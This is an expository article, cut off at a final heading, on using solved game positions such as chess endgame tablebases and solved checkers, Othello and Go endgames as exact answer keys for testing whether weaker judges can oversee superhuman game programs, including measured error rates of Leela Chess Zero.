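# Solved game positions as ground truth for testing oversight of superhuman play

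## Why superhuman moves are hard to check and what solved positions offer

A game position is solved when exhaustive computation or a proof has established whether perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. Chess as a whole has not been solved, but a great many chess positions with few pieces have. Researchers can use these positions to test oversight of AI by showing a person or a weak program a move from a much stronger program, asking whether the move is sound, and checking the answer against the known result.

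One of these positions has a king, rook and knight against a king and two knights. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) gives the solution. Moving the king to e6 wins for White, and every other legal move lets Black draw. The two sides are not in contact and White has no threat to meet, yet the king move leads to checkmate 262 moves later with perfect play by both sides, ignoring the tournament rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Helmut Conrady, the computer-chess journalist who found the position, wrote that "only the chess god Caissa knows why" White must play this move. White would mate 141 moves sooner if the black king started one square to the left, and the game would be a draw if it started one square to the right.

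The rest of the solution looks wrong to a strong player. White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, then hems in the black knights, then lets them go again for thirty or forty moves. Yet eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that keep the win. If a program recommended the king move to a club player in the middle of a game, the player could not easily check it. Asking for the reason would not help, because nobody has found one. Playing on would settle little unless both sides then played perfectly for 262 moves. The player could trust the program because it usually wins, but its record does not show that this particular move is right.

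Many surprising moves are much easier to check. In 1895 the Glasgow chess columnist G. E. Barbier published a position as a draw, and Fernando Saavedra, a priest and a weak player, pointed out that White wins by promoting a pawn to a rook instead of the stronger queen. The move looks absurd and was hard to find, but a beginner can verify it in a few minutes. If White promotes to a queen, Black can give up a rook with check, and capturing it leaves Black with no legal move, which is a draw. This trick fails if White promotes to a rook. The king move to e6 is also hard to find, but it is close to impossible for a human to check, and the difficulty of checking is what matters for supervision.

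### Scalable oversight and the trouble with testing it

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which people or weaker systems supervise AI systems whose work they could not do or fully check themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". An older definition, by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerned how to train a model with a limited amount of human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions. In chess, the older problem is how few of an engine's moves a grandmaster needs to look at, while the newer one is that the grandmaster can look at every move and still be unable to tell whether it is good.

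An overseer can be an AI system or a person. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, like the club player with a recommended move.

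One remedy is to improve the human judges through better selection, better training and interfaces that point them to the important decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that this will fall short, because human judgement has limits that no interface removes. More ambitious proposals split a hard question into parts that people can check, or have two AI systems argue before a judge. The same paper also questions the splitting approach, because the parts still require judgement and existing methods cannot combine verdicts that are uncertain and correlated. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* had found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

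Experiments to test whether any of these methods works are awkward to set up. If people know the right answers, they can check the judge's verdicts, but they hardly need the method. Bowman and colleagues concede that with the models of 2022 such techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome". People do need the method when nobody is better than the system, but then nobody can check the verdicts. A confident judge and a panel of similar judges who agree may all be wrong about the same move for the same reason.

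### The sandwich design and its missing top layer

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way round this for models of middling ability. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then test whether the less capable group can be helped to reach the judgements of the more capable one. Cotra called this "sandwiching". In the standard example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed both good research and a great deal of rubbish, without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

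Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol with three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill that it requires. The model has most of that knowledge, but the non-experts cannot rely on it to use the knowledge as they wish. The experts could oversee the task properly, but they assess the outcome only after the non-experts declare themselves satisfied. Earlier help from them would spoil the exercise, which is a rehearsal for a time when there will be no experts to ask. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, for users who direct a software-writing model in ordinary language, and measures a method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with it.

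The ordering of the layers has to hold in practice. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one of the five participants outperformed the model, and they excluded that person from the results. They also relaxed the design in a way that matters here, by marking multiple-choice questions against an answer key instead of calling in experts at the end.

An exam key, however, comes from people who know the subject. Once a model is better than all of them, a sandwiching experiment has no experts to place above it. Cotra discusses this problem in an appendix, with the hope that a method that has worked in several domains, and for judges at several levels of ability, will keep working when the model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Cotra sees no particular reason why it should stop working at that point. That may well be right, but it is an extrapolation, because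 sandwiching with human experts can only provide evidence about models that are still below the best humans.

Some researchers instead try to extend what human supervision can cover. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any single expert. It estimates a system's accuracy largely from "complementary labels", which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. This method doesn't require a full answer key, but it does require people who can rule answers out, and no one can do that for the king move to e6.

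Solved positions provide ground truth through computation. A program works backwards from finished games and records the result of every position it reaches. Nobody has to understand the moves to produce this answer key, so human skill doesn't limit its accuracy.

Cotra considered board games, and granted that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. But Cotra wanted to study how to train a model on a task with no exact training signal, and set games aside because Go has one. The win or loss is enough to bring out the program's full strength. This seems a sound reason not to study the *training* of Go programs, but a weaker reason not to use games to study *judges*. The signal arrives only at the end of the game, so it cannot help someone who must accept or refuse a move in the middle.

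### Values, engines and ratings

Chess is a finite game of perfect information: both players see the whole position, and chance plays no part. It is also zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, score finished games from White's side, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Every other position then gets its value from the positions one move further on:

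$$v(p) = \begin{cases} \max_{p'} v(p') & \text{if White is to move in } p \\ \min_{p'} v(p') & \text{if Black is to move in } p \end{cases}$$

Here p′ ranges over the positions that a legal move can reach. This number is the game-theoretic value, the result when both sides play perfectly from there on. It involves no probability and takes only the three values.

*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) defines a mistake as a move that worsens the position's value for the player who makes it. This definition is more lenient than a chess teacher's would be. A player who takes a hundred moves to win when ten would have been enough has made no mistake, as long as every move kept the win. In a lost position, no move is a mistake because the value can't get any worse.

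In principle the rule settles every position, including the opening one, but there are far too many positions to work through. Haque and colleagues report that databases called endgame tablebases give exact values for all endgames of up to seven pieces. Lichess, a free chess server, describes another tablebase that covers some eight-piece endgames. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, says that the correct lines in such databases can look "artificial" and counterintuitive.

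In unsolved positions, programs estimate the result. An engine is a program that plays by search and estimated evaluations, without a guarantee of being right. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) lists the main parts of a standard engine, which include a generator of legal moves, a search that looks some way ahead, and an evaluation that scores positions by such things as material, pawn structure and king safety. The search passes scores back by the same rule of maxima and minima as above, but it mostly starts from guesses about unfinished games, while the exact computation starts from finished ones. So when Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, gives a position 0.3 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the number is a forecast, and the true result is −1, 0 or 1.

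Players and engines are compared by Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses, by more when the result is a surprise. If A has rating $E_A$ and B has $E_B$, A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 1,000 gives about 0.997. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, and the best engines are far above 3000. Ratings come entirely from results against other players, so they don't measure how far even the strongest engine is from perfect play.

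### Three roles, and two things one might judge

An experimenter can use these pieces to rebuild the sandwich for a superhuman player. An engine, as the strong player, proposes a move, and a person or weaker program, as the judge, accepts or refuses it. The tablebase is the hidden ground truth, which the experimenter consults only after the verdict. Ratings measure the gap between player and judge, and the experimenter can widen it by choosing a weaker judge or, as a commenter under Cotra's essay suggested for such experiments in general, by giving a capable judge too little time.

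The engine must not have access to the solved results either. Commercial programs have long consulted tablebases during play, as ChessBase describes, and an engine that does so makes no mistakes in the positions they cover. A judge could then score perfectly by accepting every move. The positions also need careful selection, because there is no bad move to catch when every legal move keeps the result.

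The judge has to assess a single move, which is much harder than assessing a whole game. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) notes that people can easily tell whether a chess program wins but cannot determine the truth about its individual moves. They also cannot infer the quality of the moves from the result, because a won game may contain mistakes that the opponent failed to punish, and a loss does not show which move caused it. Lichess gives an ending from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi in which White had a win that was tricky even with an engine's help. The game was drawn, and the result alone does not show that White had missed a win.

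Results over many games reliably measure an engine's strength, which is enough for choosing an engine. They are not much use to someone who has to act on a single recommendation against an opponent who will punish the rare bad one.

A tablebase gives only a move's game-theoretic value, which is less than a player at the board wants to know. Miller and colleagues point out that two moves can have the same value because both keep a draw, while one leads to a position no grandmaster would ever misplay and the other gives the opponent problems at every turn. The second is plainly the better move against a fallible opponent. A judge who rejected the first as weak would therefore have a point, but the rejection would count as an error when checked against the tablebase.

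## How positions are solved and what the databases contain

Retrograde analysis, a backward computation, produces these answers. Hsu (2025), in *Open and End Game Databases*, credits Ken Thompson with the first systematic study of it for chess, in 1986. Searching forwards from each position would take far too long, because the program can't determine a result until its lines of play reach the end of the game, and the number of lines grows exponentially with their length.

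### Working backwards from checkmate

The ending of king and rook against king is small enough to show every step. Suppose White has the rook. The program lists every legal placement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and looks for those in which Black is in checkmate. One of them has the white king on b6, the rook on h8 and the black king on a8. The rook gives check along the back rank and the white king guards a7 and b7, so the black king cannot escape. The program labels this position lost for Black.

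The program then steps back one move. Suppose the kings stand on the same squares, the rook is on h7 and White is to move. White can move the rook to h8 and reach the position that the program has just labelled, so this position is a win for White. White's other moves don't matter, because one winning move is enough.

The test is stricter when Black is to move. The program labels the position lost only if every legal move leads to a position already labelled a White win. With the rook on h7 and the kings on b6 and a8, Black can only move to b8, and White then mates with the rook on h8, so the position is lost. If the black king starts on b8, it has two moves. Moving to a8 allows mate at once, but from c8 the king can answer the rook's check on h8 by escaping to d7. The program therefore leaves this position unlabelled until a later pass has labelled the position with the king on c8.

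Each pass labels the wins and losses one step further from mate, until a pass changes nothing. Any position still unlabeled is a draw, because an earlier pass would have labeled it if either side could force mate. These draws include positions in which Black can take an unguarded rook. The program has to mark stalemates as draws before it begins. It would otherwise count them as losses, because the test that every move loses is trivially met when a side has no legal moves.

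The program can also record how many single moves the game will last if the winner hurries and the loser holds out. Seen from the side to move, this distance is

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \text{ is checkmate} \\ 1 + \min_{p' \text{ lost}} d(p') & \text{if } p \text{ is won} \\ 1 + \max_{p'} d(p') & \text{if } p \text{ is lost} \end{cases}$$

where p′ ranges over the positions one move further on, and "lost" means lost for the player who moves there. In the rook ending White never needs more than 16 moves to mate.

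Programs for larger endings avoid rescanning the whole list at every pass. Hsu describes a common method in which the program stores, for each position, the number of moves whose outcome is still unknown. When the program labels a position as won for the side to move, it finds the positions that could have led there in one move and lowers each of their counts by one. If a position's count reaches zero, every move from it loses.

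### Why smaller endings come first

If Black captures the rook, only the two kings remain. That position is not on the program's list, so its value has to come from elsewhere. Because the same happens in every ending where a capture is possible, database builders must finish all the endings with fewer pieces before they start on a larger one.

Promoting a pawn leads to a different ending with the same number of pieces, so that ending must also be solved first. Lichess' *Op1* explains that a builder of eight-piece tables would start with the endings that have no pawns, go on to those with one pawn, whose promotions lead back to the pawnless ones, and continue up to six pawns. Counting promotions to lesser pieces, the ending of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. If every pawn became a queen, it would depend on only 8, but the database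 would give wrong results wherever the right move is an underpromotion, as in the Saavedra position.

According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the complete seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions. Compressed, they take up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. Bojun Guo generated them in five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

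There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ eight-piece positions, roughly ninety times the number of seven-piece positions. In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the generator that Guo used, announced another that can in principle build eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted under the name syzygy, he estimated that the full set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and thought the main obstacle would be finding someone to store it.

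Marc Bourzutschky computed the partial eight-piece set that Lichess released in February 2026. It takes up 63 TiB and holds about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions. That is only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but it includes about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games.

The set is useful because every position in it has at least one white pawn and one black pawn that face each other on the same file, such as a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. If these are the only two pawns, the program can therefore solve the ending without any other eight-piece table. The restriction also leaves far fewer positions to solve. Two pawns of opposite colours can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, but only 8 × 15 = 120 of these, about 5%, are opposing pairs.

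A third pawn may be free to promote, but the opposing pair remains when it does, so the new position belongs to an ending that the program has already solved. The builder can keep adding pawns in this way, and only a capture can lead out of the restricted set. Lichess suggests that such positions are so common in practice because a game starts with eight opposing pairs and at least one often survives until eight pieces are left. The set leaves out very lopsided endings, in which one side has only a king and a pawn. Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have also computed some nine-piece endings with two opposing pairs and no other pawns.

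An experimenter who wants test positions from endings that people play can now use eight-piece endings, but these will all have facing pawns. A judge's score on them may not hold for endings without facing pawns.

### Mistakes, and three ways to measure progress

With a value for every position, an experimenter can mark any move by comparing two entries. If v is the value from White's side, a move from p to p′ is a mistake exactly when

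$$v(p') \neq v(p)$$

The formula doesn't need to include the direction of the change in value, because v(p) already assumes the best move. White can't raise it and Black can't lower it, so any change is worse for the player who moved. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues mark moves this way and leave out positions that are already lost.

The rook ending has an example of each case. White has a king on b6 and a rook on h7, Black has a king on a8, and it is White's move. Moving the rook to h8 is checkmate. Moving it to g7 wastes a move but isn't a mistake, since Black must go to b8 and White then mates on g8. Moving it to b7 is a mistake because Black is not in check and has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

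Values alone are not enough for actually winning a game. A player who always picks some winning move, with no measure of progress, may shuffle back and forth for ever. Databases therefore usually store a distance as well, and their builders have used three:

- Depth to mate (DTM) is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Depth to conversion (DTC) is the number of moves to checkmate, a capture or a promotion, provided that the capture or promotion keeps the win.
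- Depth to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of moves to checkmate, a capture or a pawn move, again provided that the win survives. Captures and pawn moves reset to zero the counter for the fifty-move rule.

These measures can rank different moves first. Suppose White has a queen and a pawn on its starting square, and can mate in two moves with the queen. DTM ranks the queen move first. DTC does too, unless White can also safely capture something at once, in which case the capture ranks first even if the captured piece is irrelevant. DTZ ranks a pawn push that keeps the win equal to a capture and above the first move of a mate in two.

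The fifty-move rule justifies such moves. If one line mates in 60 moves without a capture or pawn move, and another takes 90 moves but includes a pawn move every 20, a player following DTM will choose the 60-move line, and the opponent can claim a draw ten moves before mate. Of the three measures, only DTZ reliably avoids this draw whenever the win can be saved.

The rule also changes the value of some positions. If a win takes too long, as it does after the king move to e6, the position counts as a draw in a tournament. revoof mentions a seven-piece ending in which White needs 1,034 half-moves just to force a winning capture. The result may also depend on how many moves the players have made since the last capture or pawn move, which a diagram doesn't show. An experimenter has to tell the judges whether the rule applies, and would do well to leave out positions where it changes the result.

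It is harder to tell whether the fifty-move rule spoils a win with the new eight-piece set, which stores distance to conversion (DTC). A win can survive the rule even when conversion is 60 moves away, because a pawn may move on the way and reset the count. A win that converts in 30 moves may still be spoiled if the ending that follows contains a long stretch without a capture or pawn move. The Lichess interface marks the cases it can't determine.

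### When a whole game is solved

An endgame table gives values for some of the positions in a game. Solving a whole game can mean three different things, and only one of them provides what an experimenter needs to test move-by-move judgement.

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when the value of its starting position is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex is the usual example. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. *A Brief Review of Fixed Points, Hex Game and Hex Theorem* (2025) gives the two facts behind the proof: Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for a cell the first player already occupied, they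 could play anywhere else. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof doesn't identify any winning move.

A game is *weakly solved* when its value under perfect play is known, along with a strategy that achieves this value from the starting position against any replies. Checkers was weakly solved in 2007 and Othello in 2023, and both are draws. A game is *strongly solved* when an optimal strategy is known from every legal position, in the wording of *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026).

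The proof that weakly solved checkers left many positions without a proven value. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) used retrograde analysis to compute the exact value of all 3.9 × 10¹³ positions with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forward from the opening, trying to reach those positions while examining as few of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions as possible.

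After one of Black's opening moves, for example, White has seven replies. The program proved that one of them leads to a draw. It then proved that each of the other six gives Black at least a draw, so White has nothing better and Black's opening move draws. The proof did not have to establish whether any of those six replies loses for White. If an engine played one of them and a judge called it a mistake, the proof would not settle whether the judge was right.

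The gaps in the checkers proof get larger later in the game. A program that never loses needs an answer to every move its opponent could make, but only one move of its own in each position, so most positions never come up. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. An experimenter could use checkers positions with ten pieces or fewer, where every value is known, but not positions from the opening or middle game.

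Takizawa (2023) describes the proof in *Othello is Solved* as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. It rests on about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, out of some 10²⁸ positions in the game. The resulting program never loses, but it is not guaranteed to punish a blunder.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, has since defined a kind of solution between weak and strong. It covers every position that can arise when one player, moving first or second, always makes a fixed optimal move and the other may do anything. It can grade each move of a fallible player who faces a perfect opponent, but it may not cover positions where both sides have already made mistakes, which are common in games between real players. Takizawa has built such a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. In Connect Four, the version with exact values supplied in advance needed 9,074 times fewer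 positions than the full game contains.

Awari and Connect Four are strongly solved. The Register (2002) reported that John Romein and Henri Bal had computed the best move and the outcome for all 889,063,398,406 positions in awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. They used 72 processors for 51 hours and found that the game is a draw.

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988, within about two weeks of each other. John Tromp later built a database of every position after eight single moves, from which a search could solve any later position in seconds. A table of the entire game seemed out of reach until Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced an 89.6-gigabyte table in 47 hours on a single processor core. Discs never leave the board, so positions can't repeat, and the program could work back from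 the full board one move at a time. It used logical formulas to handle large sets of positions together. Against the best defence, the first player wins in 41 single moves by starting in the centre column.

Several smaller games joined the list in 2025 and 2026:

- *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) settled a two-player game for all 15,765,750 possible deals in 92 minutes on 20 cores. There was no point in storing the results, because the program can solve any position in about 0.4 milliseconds.
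- *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) did the same for a reduced board of the single-player puzzle 2048.
- Siefke (2026) built complete databases for Konane, or Hawaiian checkers, on boards up to 6 × 6, and weak solutions up to 7 × 7. Attempts on the 8 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards ran into a limit of 21 days.
- Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found values for 23 small Go boards under a rule against repeating positions, eleven of which nobody had solved under any rules.

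Collapsi shows that an experimenter needs only a way to get the exact value of any position that comes up, not a stored table. Small games like it would take few resources to use in tests of weak programs as judges, but superhuman play at them may not mean much if few people have tried to play them well.

### Go endgames in independent parts

Go has no equivalent of the chess tables. Chess endings get simpler because captures remove pieces, but Go players keep adding stones, so a position near the end may have more stones than any earlier one. Experimenters can still solve some late positions exactly, because by then walls of safe stones may have divided the board into regions that no longer affect each other.

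Suppose three such regions remain, worth 5, 3 and 2 points to whoever plays first in each, and each region is settled after one move. The player to move takes the 5, the opponent takes the 3, and the first player takes the 2, for a net gain of 4 points. This calculation doesn't require searching the whole board. The saving grows quickly with the number of regions. Ten regions with 20 local positions each can combine in 20¹⁰ ways, or about ten trillion, but only 200 local positions need to be analysed.

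Regions in real games are harder to analyze. A move may threaten a larger one in the same region, and the opponent may ignore the threat and play elsewhere, so the analysis has to allow either side to make several moves in a row there. A single number can't record all this. Combinatorial game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with sums of independent games, assigns each region a more complicated value and gives rules for adding and comparing these values. Martin Müller's decomposition search, from 1995, identifies the regions, searches each one, computes their values and picks the moves that are optimal for the whole board.

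Haque, Husna and colleagues applied it to 22 problems published by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe in 1994. White can win each problem by only half a point, so any mistake by White loses the game. People had checked by hand that the regions were independent, and the researchers altered the safe territories so that a computer could check this too. They then let the exact solver play itself from nine of the problems, which gave 126 more positions, each with a full list of optimal moves.

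The solutions to these positions are correct in the same sense as those in a chess tablebase, but the positions are far less typical of the game because the starting problems were constructed to split into independent parts. A judge's performance on them is evidence about that kind of endgame, and extending the result to Go in general would require further evidence.

### How far to trust the answers

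If the database is wrong about a position, the experimenter will mark a correct judge as mistaken. Solving the positions takes trillions of steps over months, and a software bug, a damaged file or a memory error could corrupt the result.

A programmer can test a finished table against itself, since each entry must follow from the entries one move further on. For games with cycles, labels of win, draw and loss are not enough for this test. The positions in a closed loop could all be labelled as White wins, each justified by the next, even though the loop never reaches mate. Distances rule this out, because they have to fall as the winner makes progress. The test cannot detect a rule that the program gets wrong throughout, because the entries would still agree with each other.

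Regenerating a table with an independent program gives much stronger evidence. De Man's new generator solved the ending of king and four knights against king and two rooks, which has about 295 billion positions with White to move. White wins about 59 billion of them, loses 13 billion and draws the rest. The statistics were identical to those Bourzutschky had obtained with a separate program. Two tables with equal totals could still differ on individual positions, but errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly in counts this large. Böck likewise confirmed earlier position counts and partial results for Connect Four.

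The comparison also explains why the chess tables include some positions that could never occur in a legal game. A forum member noticed one among de Man's samples, in which two knights were giving check at once. In reply, syzygy said that such positions could be removed, but that the totals would then no longer match Bourzutschky's. The tables are still right about how play would continue from these positions, but an experimenter who samples at random should remove them because a strong player may notice that something is off.

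For weakly solved games, the arguments that a computing error would not matter apply only to the value of the starting position, so they don't help a test that uses a position whose recorded value is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results throughout and had parts of the computation independently verified. They add that an error 40 single moves from the start would almost certainly not change the value of checkers as a whole. Takizawa argues similarly that a stray hardware fault would be very unlikely to overturn the draw in Othello.

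Some older results can't be checked this way. Kharma and Schintke point out that earlier solutions of empty Go boards were published without the programs that produced them. They have released their own program with the record of every run.

Their work also shows how much a simplified rule can matter. Most earlier solvers used a basic rule against immediate recapture, with special conventions for longer repetitions, so that a position's value would not depend on how the players had reached it. The written Chinese rules are stricter and forbid repeating any earlier whole-board position. Both rules give the same result on nearly all small boards, but on the 4 × 7 board Black wins all 28 points under the simplified rule and only 12 under the stricter one. Kharma and Schintke identify the move at which the published best line fails.

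Chess tables simplify the rules less, though they ignore castling. Castling is possible in fewer than 0.2% of eight-piece positions, and an experimenter can easily avoid those. The fifty-move rule is a bigger potential source of error.

These databases are still much better than an answer key compiled from expert opinion. Hsu describes a collection of verdicts on about 140,000 combinations of material in Chinese chess. Researchers took some verdicts from books and one expert's entries, but generated most of them with rules that extended these to similar cases. When they checked related verdicts for contradictions, they found that about one in twelve was severely wrong, and they revised a third of the collection.

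## How often superhuman programs are wrong

Once positions are solved, a researcher can count a program's mistakes in them. After solving awari, John Romein and Henri Bal tested Marvin and Softwari, two top programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Marvin chose a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%, according to *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025).

Even the best chess engines make mistakes that their ratings do not reveal. *PAWN* (2026) gives a rating of 3692 for Stockfish 18, an open-source engine. That is 810 points above Magnus Carlsen's record and, if the human and computer scales match, means an expected score of about 0.99 per game against a player at that record rating. But with perfect play every game of chess would have the same result, and Haque and colleagues point out that the games engines play against themselves include wins for both sides.

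### Policy, value and search

The most thorough count is of errors by Leela Chess Zero, whose design follows DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position and gives two outputs. The *policy* assigns each legal move a probability, higher for moves that look promising. The *value* is a forecast of the game's result, between −1 and 1. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest probability.

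The search improves on this choice through a series of simulations. Each simulation follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. In AlphaZero's version, a simulation takes at each step the move *a* with the largest

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

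Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after the move, P(a) is its policy, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The factor c sets how widely the search explores. Early on, the policy largely determines which moves the search tries. The second term shrinks as a move gets more simulations, so the averages matter more. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

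Looking ahead helps because the position after a strong move is often easier to evaluate than the one before it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives an example from another chess network. The network estimated an 82.3% chance of losing in a position where a queen sacrifice forces mate. After the queen captured on c8, its estimate was a 100% chance of winning.

### Leela's mistakes in small endings

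Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with a tablebase in three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings. They tested every position that was not already lost and in which at least one legal move was a mistake. They used a strong and a weak network from the same training run, rated 3062 and 1717 respectively in games between versions of the program. The weak network had received only 60 updates since it played at random.

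The three-piece endings gave little trouble. In 54,031 positions the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with 400 simulations per move. The four-piece endings, in which each side has a king and one other piece, produced these totals:

| Ending | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong network alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
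| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Without search, the strong network was wrong in about one position in 430. With 400 simulations, the rate fell to one in 29,000. Haque's master's thesis, which gives a fuller account of the study, also reports a run with 1,600 simulations that left 89 mistakes across all six endings, or one in 232,000. Training also made a great difference, as the strong network made fewer mistakes without any search than the weak one did with 1,600 simulations.

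Only a very large test could measure errors this rare. A random sample of 10,000 queen-against-queen positions would have an 84% chance of containing none of the 36 mistakes. Leela sometimes evaluates equivalent positions differently, so researchers can catch some of its errors without the exact answers, but they need those answers to calculate an error rate.

These rates do not translate directly into mistakes per game. The test left out positions where a mistake was impossible, but actual play includes them, which lowers the rate. The test also weighted every legal arrangement of the pieces equally, including many that no sensible game would produce. The program ran on a single graphics card with far less search than it would have in a serious match.

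Haque and colleagues sorted positions by *decision depth* to see which ones lead to mistakes. In a won position, this is the distance to mate, counted in single moves. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any of the losing moves, so it reflects how far ahead a player might have to look to see that a move loses. Even a small search removed nearly all the mistakes at shallow depths. In queen against rook, none remained below a depth of about 35. The mistakes that remained at greater depths followed no simple pattern.

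The network without search instead did worst at depths that few positions have, even when the win was only a few moves away. This is probably because it was trained on few such positions, although the researchers did not count them.

In the thesis, Haque also tested one five-piece ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen), using a random sample of 1% of its positions. After Haque removed illegal positions and those that offered no real choice, 830,716 were left. The strong network was wrong in 1.86% of these without search and in 0.028% (about one in 3,600) with 1,600 simulations. The error rate with search was about 64 times the four-piece rate with the same search. Some of that increase must come from the choice of ending, which Haque picked because it is difficult.

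Long wins were not always hard to find. The longest win in this five-piece ending takes 131 single moves, and only two of White's four king moves preserve it. Leela chose one of those two both with and without search.

### Two positions, and the limits of longer search

One queen-against-queen position shows how search corrects the network. White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, Black has a king on c6 and a queen on h1, and Black is to move. Black wins by checking with the queen on g1. Checking on a1 only draws, because White can block with the queen on a6, which checks the black king. Black can then do no better than exchange queens, leaving only the two kings.

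The policy is 0.1065 for the drawing move and 0.0974 for the winning one, so without search the network plays the wrong move. Its value estimates distinguish the two moves much better. From Black's side, the value is 0.0067 after the drawing move and 0.3477 after the winning one. At equal numbers of simulations, the second term in the formula is only 9% larger for the drawing move, too little to offset the difference in value, so the search settles on the winning move after a few simulations.

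The second position takes far longer. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5, although mate can take 30 moves. Moving the king to c3 only draws, because Black replies with the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and capturing it is stalemate. The same trick almost saved Black in the Saavedra position.

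The value is wrong here, as well as the policy. It is 0.9144 after the king move to c3, where the true result is a draw, and 0.8501 after the winning move to d3. The search can correct this only by averaging in the values of many later positions, and the early overestimates shrink slowly. Leela uses 800 simulations per move in its training games. With 1,600 it still plays the king to c3, and that move has the highest average value until about 6,000. It doesn't choose a winning move until about 12,000.

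A club player who saw the stalemate could explain in a minute what was wrong with the king move to c3. So an error that takes the program thousands of simulations to correct can be easy for a person to check, if they happen to look in the right place.

More search can also replace a good move with a bad one. In one position from the five-piece ending, White is in check and has two winning replies. Leela's search chooses one of them for the first 36 simulations, then switches to moves that only draw. It doesn't return to a winning move until after 80,187 simulations. Within that range, a judge who ran the program a hundred times longer might still have received a wrong move, either the same one or another.

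### Stockfish and the engines of today

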